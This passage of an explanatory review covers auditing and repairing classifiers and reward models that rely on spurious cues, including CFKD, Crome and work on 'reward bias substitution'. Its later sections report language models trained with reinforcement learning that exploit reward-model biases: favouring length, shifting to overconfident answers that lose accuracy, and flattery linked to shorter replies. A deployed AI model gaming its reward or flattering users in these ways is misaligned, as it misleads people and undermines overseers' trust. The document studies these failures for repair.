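Removing racial information from the code wouldn't prevent this and might even encourage it. If the position of the collarbones helps to predict race, training rewards the second network for removing that information too. The diffusion model must then generate a new position, which will tend to be typical of the new group. The checks on the generator wouldn't detect the mistake, because an X-ray with its collarbones in the typical position is harder to distinguish from the target group's real X-rays and so would score better.

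Correlated changes can also hide a bias. Suppose a classifier gives higher estimates of disease for one racial group but lower estimates for portable X-rays. If the generator changes both features together, the two effects may cancel, and race will appear to have no effect on the estimate.

A classifier that fails the test may still treat groups differently in practice, because its real patients differ in the same correlated ways. The result can therefore help a hospital assess whether its classifier affects groups unequally. To fix the problem, a developer needs to know which feature is responsible, since dependence on portable X-rays calls for different training data than dependence on bone density. Ma and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, which makes it doubtful that any single change to an X-ray could count as changing only race.

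The simplest way for an auditor to narrow the question is to edit a visible feature instead of the demographic label, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they changed the colour of the images. For X-rays, the auditor could convert only images taken in the same way, or give the generator a label for the type of X-ray and keep that label fixed. Ma and colleagues note that their generator could accept several attributes at once. This works only for correlated features that somebody has already identified and labelled.

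Using the classifier to guide the edits also helps, because the generator is then less likely to change features that don't affect the classifier's output. But this guidance can't separate two features that both affect the output if the generator changes them together, as the uncertainty about skin tone and lighting shows.

### Image-moderation filters and image reward models

The audits above all concern medical images or faces, so their results can't show which cues influence an image-moderation filter, which screens pictures for violent or sexual content. They also can't show which cues influence ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, reward models that score generated pictures by predicting how well people will think they fit a prompt.

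The matched pictures in *Bias at the End of the Score* come closer to an audit of such reward models. But they weren't strict counterfactuals, so an effect that appears to come from skin tone could partly come from the picture's background or style.

The colour shift from the dermatology audit would be an easy first test for a moderation filter. It needs no generator, so gaps in a generator's training data don't matter. Tinting a harmless holiday photo doesn't make it harmful, so a filter that blocks the photo only after it is tinted has made a mistake. The test would also show whether the filter is sensitive to lighting before the auditor tries to measure the effect of skin tone.

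Image reward models need more care to audit because the prompt determines what is relevant. A change of background shouldn't affect the score much if the prompt is "a doctor", but it should if the prompt is "a doctor in a hospital". To test whether skin tone affects the score, an auditor would have to change only the skin tone and check that the generator hadn't also altered the doctor's clothes, pose, expression or surroundings.

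## Does retraining on counterfactuals remove the reliance?

Repairing a model also tests the audit. Suppose an audit finds that a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag. If the finding is right, retraining the classifier to ignore the tag should make it more accurate on photos where the tag points to the wrong answer. If the audit's counterfactual edits only exploited quirks of one network, retraining on them should barely improve that accuracy.

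### Relabelling the counterfactuals

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turn this idea into a training method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). It needs a biased classifier, a method of generating counterfactuals and a teacher who knows the task. The teacher can be a person. Most of the experiments used an oracle instead, a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. The method works as follows:

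1. SCE edits each image until the classifier changes its verdict.
2. The teacher compares the edited image with the original and decides whether the right answer has changed as well.
3. If the right answer is still the same, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. CFKD discards the rest.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged data, generates new counterfactuals from the retrained classifier and repeats the process.

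For example, the blond-hair classifier relied on gender. When SCE flips its prediction by adding a beard to a blond woman, the teacher still labels the hair blond, so the edited photo enters the training data as a blond man. Edits like this fill the groups that the data lack, which weakens the correlation between hair colour and gender. Edits that change the hair colour mostly add to groups that are already large.

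The validation images contain the same correlation, so CFKD uses feedback accuracy to determine when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals made from those images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

The teacher's labels are essential. On the synthetic squares, the classifier improved when the teacher was a person, an oracle or a program that checked which region had changed. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's performance fell to chance, so the extra images alone don't explain the improvement.

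But CFKD also raised accuracy when the researchers had planted no correlation, which they attribute to other, unknown cues. The oracle had also learned from more data than the classifier, and some of that knowledge may have passed to the classifier. Auditing the classifier again after retraining therefore gives stronger evidence about a particular cue than a rise in accuracy does. In Bender and colleagues' published examples, the counterfactuals for the smile classifier changed the tag before retraining and the mouth afterwards.

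### Gain as a score for the edits

In their paper on SCE, Bender and colleagues use CFKD to compare editing methods. They measure accuracy on test images without the spurious correlation, before and after retraining:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A negative gain means that the retrained classifier makes more mistakes.

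| Task and classifier | SCE | ACE | FastDiME | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with planted tag, ResNet-18 | 69.6% | 37.8% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Smile with planted tag, vision transformer | 30.9% | 16.0% | 0.2% | −0.4% |
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 93.4% | 0.0% | −3.3% | 9.3% |
| Tissue images, ResNet-18 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 16.3% | −3.8% |

These results support the earlier check with a copy of the classifier. Few of DiME's flips on the tagged photos had worked on the copy, and retraining on DiME's edits hardly helped.

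The exact scores are less reliable. When Bender and colleagues repeated the comparison in the CFKD paper, accuracy on the tagged photos rose from 51.4% to 79.6% with SCE and to 79.4% with ACE, a gain of about 58% for each. On the squares, FastDiME raised accuracy from 51.1% to 88.1%, a gain of 76%, compared with −3.3% in the first comparison. SCE came first both times, but a low gain in one experiment doesn't prove that a method's edits are uninformative.

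### Repair with eight images per rare group

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study compared CFKD with four other repair methods. The tasks were the squares, smiling (with a watermark of varying opacity as the cue), blond hair (gender), cancer in tissue samples (the hospital's colour cast) and the growth stage of ovarian follicles (size). Every task except the follicles had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the groups that broke the correlation had eight training and two validation images. Each task had one version with two of these rare groups and another with one.

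Two of the rival methods come from research on robust training. DFR retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high error. The other two first find the direction in the network's internal state that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, much as *One Bias After Another* does for reward models, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it during retraining.

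The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups (each class with and without the cue). The last column gives accuracy on the worst group before and after CFKD.

| Task | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Worst group with CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 1.8 → 88.3 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 12.0 → 78.0 |
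| Smiling, two | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 7.3 → 51.2 |
| Smiling, one | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 1.0 → 84.4 |
| Blond hair, two | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 38.2 → 52.1 |
| Blond hair, one | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 40.6 → 67.9 |
| Tissue, two | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 9.2 → 45.9 |
| Tissue, one | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 42.1 → 36.2 |
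| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 48.1 → 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine tasks. The last column shows that it usually reduced the reliance without removing it. On the smiling task with two rare groups, for example, the repaired classifier still misclassified about half of its worst group.

On one version of the tissue task, CFKD didn't help at all. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited images but couldn't tell why. The edits looked plausible. Some changed the cells and others changed only the colour, but it takes a pathologist to judge them properly.

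The comparison wasn't entirely even. The rival methods received the true group label of every image, which a developer rarely has. When Delzer and Bender tried to recover the groups by clustering heatmaps, they got usable labels for only five of the nine tasks. CFKD needs no group labels, but its oracle had trained on balanced data. DFR had to reuse training images that the classifier had mostly memorised, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. With two validation images per rare group, choosing the best settings for the rival methods depended partly on luck.

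The study isn't independent evidence either. Sidney Bender co-wrote the papers on CFKD and SCE as well as this one, and five of the nine CFKD scores are identical to those in the CFKD paper. DFR's score on the follicles rose from 73.3 in that paper to 82.7 here, 1.2 points behind CFKD on a test set of about 150 images.

### Crome: training on what should matter

Bharadwaj et al. and He et al. repaired reward models by adding known cues to rejected answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces Crome, a method that doesn't need a list of spurious cues. Crome's training data include two kinds of generated pairs.

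For pairs that differ in quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities, such as accuracy, that should determine the score for a given prompt. It then makes a good answer worse, or a bad answer better, in one of these respects. The better version gets the label "preferred".

For neutral pairs, Crome takes two answers and puts them under an unrelated question. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a 17th-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Neither answers the question, so the label is a tie, whatever their length or polish. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

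−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Gemini's rewrites introduce unintended changes, but Crome uses Gemini both to improve answers and to damage them. The rewrite is preferred when it improves the answer and rejected when it damages it, so learning to recognise Gemini's style helps a reward model less.

The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other prompts to the training data. All the reward models started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model. The pairwise models take both answers as input together, while the single-score model, the usual kind, scores each answer separately.

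| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, single-score | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| reWordBench, pairwise | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter, pairwise | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The last row is the most relevant, because a preference for long answers would lead to mistakes on exactly these 761 pairs. On RewardBench, Crome's pairwise model beat RRM by 5.3 points, but its single-score model beat RRM by only 2.0 and did worse on the harder chat questions. On reWordBench, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, but did 31 points worse when the alteration was appended code.

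Because Gemini chose the qualities, a reward model could miss the same things Gemini misses. The pairwise model didn't simply copy Gemini's judgement, since it scored 2.9 points higher than Gemini on RewardBench. These tests still don't show how much each cue contributes to the scores after training, but an auditor could estimate each cue's average effect before and after training to find out.

### Equal rewards for prompts that differ in race or gender

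A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and change how the language model trains on its scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, from October 2026, uses this approach to address demographic differences that reinforcement learning had widened. It trains on about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, each labeled by whether the difference matters for the task. When it doesn't matter, the trained model should answer both prompts equally well.

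GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, can't ensure this because it compares only answers to the same prompt. Comparing average scores across the two prompts isn't reliable either, because score differences are meaningful only within the same prompt.

The proposed solution scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, with answers y and y′. A set of fixed rules, τ, swaps words such as "she" and "he" so that an answer fits the other prompt. Training then adds a penalty for unequal averages:

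½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

In the first bracket, both sets of answers refer to a woman and respond to the prompt about a woman, so any constant the reward model adds to scores for that prompt cancels out.

The paper reports smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality, and the language models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal treatment, because the reward model could score warm answers for one group the same as detailed answers for the other. The reward model also keeps its bias, so a developer who later trains a language model with it but without the penalty can bring back the differences between groups.

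### When a fix moves the bias elsewhere

Correcting a reward model's reliance on one cue can also lead the language model trained on it to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this problem and argues that the usual tests of a corrected reward model can't detect it. Those tests score a fixed set of answers, but a language model trained on the corrected scores will write different ones.

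The argument starts with a correction for length. On the fixed answers, the developer fits the score as a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence, plus a remainder, and subtracts the length term:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · length(y)

where g is the fitted weight. If the developer repeats the fit on the same answers, the weight for length is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction therefore passes this test by construction, whatever happens in training.

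Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting language model. The ideal result of training is

P(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The result depends on the starting model as well as on the scores. In a simple case, the score is w₁ · length + w₂ · confidence, and both features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers. Training then changes average confidence by

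(w₁ · c + w₂ · v) / β

where v is the variance of confidence and c its covariance with length. Removing length from the score deletes the term w₁ · c. If the starting model hedges more in its long answers, c is negative, and deleting the term makes the trained model more confident. Answers from other language models may have a different covariance, so a test on them can't predict this.

*Reward Bias Substitution* sorts the results of a correction by whether the trained model's answers improved and whether another spurious feature shifted.

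| Quality of the answers | No other spurious feature shifts | Another one shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The paper then proves that no score computed on the fixed answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four starting models for which the same correction produces these four results, one for each model. The fixed answers, the reward model and the true quality of every answer are the same in all four cases, so any benchmark score is too.

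This shows that such benchmarks can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that corrections usually fail. According to a second theorem, answers from language models trained before and after the correction can distinguish the results. This is true almost by definition, since the categories describe those answers. Distinguishing the results also requires a measure of true quality, which is the hard part in practice.

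### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To show substitution in practice, the researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, minus a length penalty. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
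| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear whether this was substitution. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of how much the reward model favoured length, so part of the effect may be overcorrection. The proposed mechanism is still plausible for this reward model. *One Bias After Another* found that it often failed to prefer a correct answer that hedged, and cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer.

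The researchers also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among these, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. Three of the same researchers had proposed the other correction in *One Bias After Another*. It still improved results for four of the five models.

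Length is also linked to sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although flattery did not increase significantly in the Llama model.

### How to check a repair

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published corrections and finds none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve improved the answers of a trained or selected model, but their papers don't report enough about other spurious features. The papers on the remaining 13 don't measure the quality of such answers. None of the papers measure confidence.

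The paper recommends using the corrected reward model to train a language model briefly, or to pick the best of several answers, and repeating this with at least two unrelated starting models. The developer should compare correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the correction. The spread of the scores also matters, because doubling every score leaves rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

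Even then, the developer can rule out substitution only among the features they measured. An open-ended search like Wang and colleagues' could extend the check to other features if it sampled from the newly trained language model, whose answers are the most likely to contain a replacement cue. CFKD does something similar for images by generating new counterfactuals from the retrained classifier, but Delzer and Bender ran only one round to save computation.
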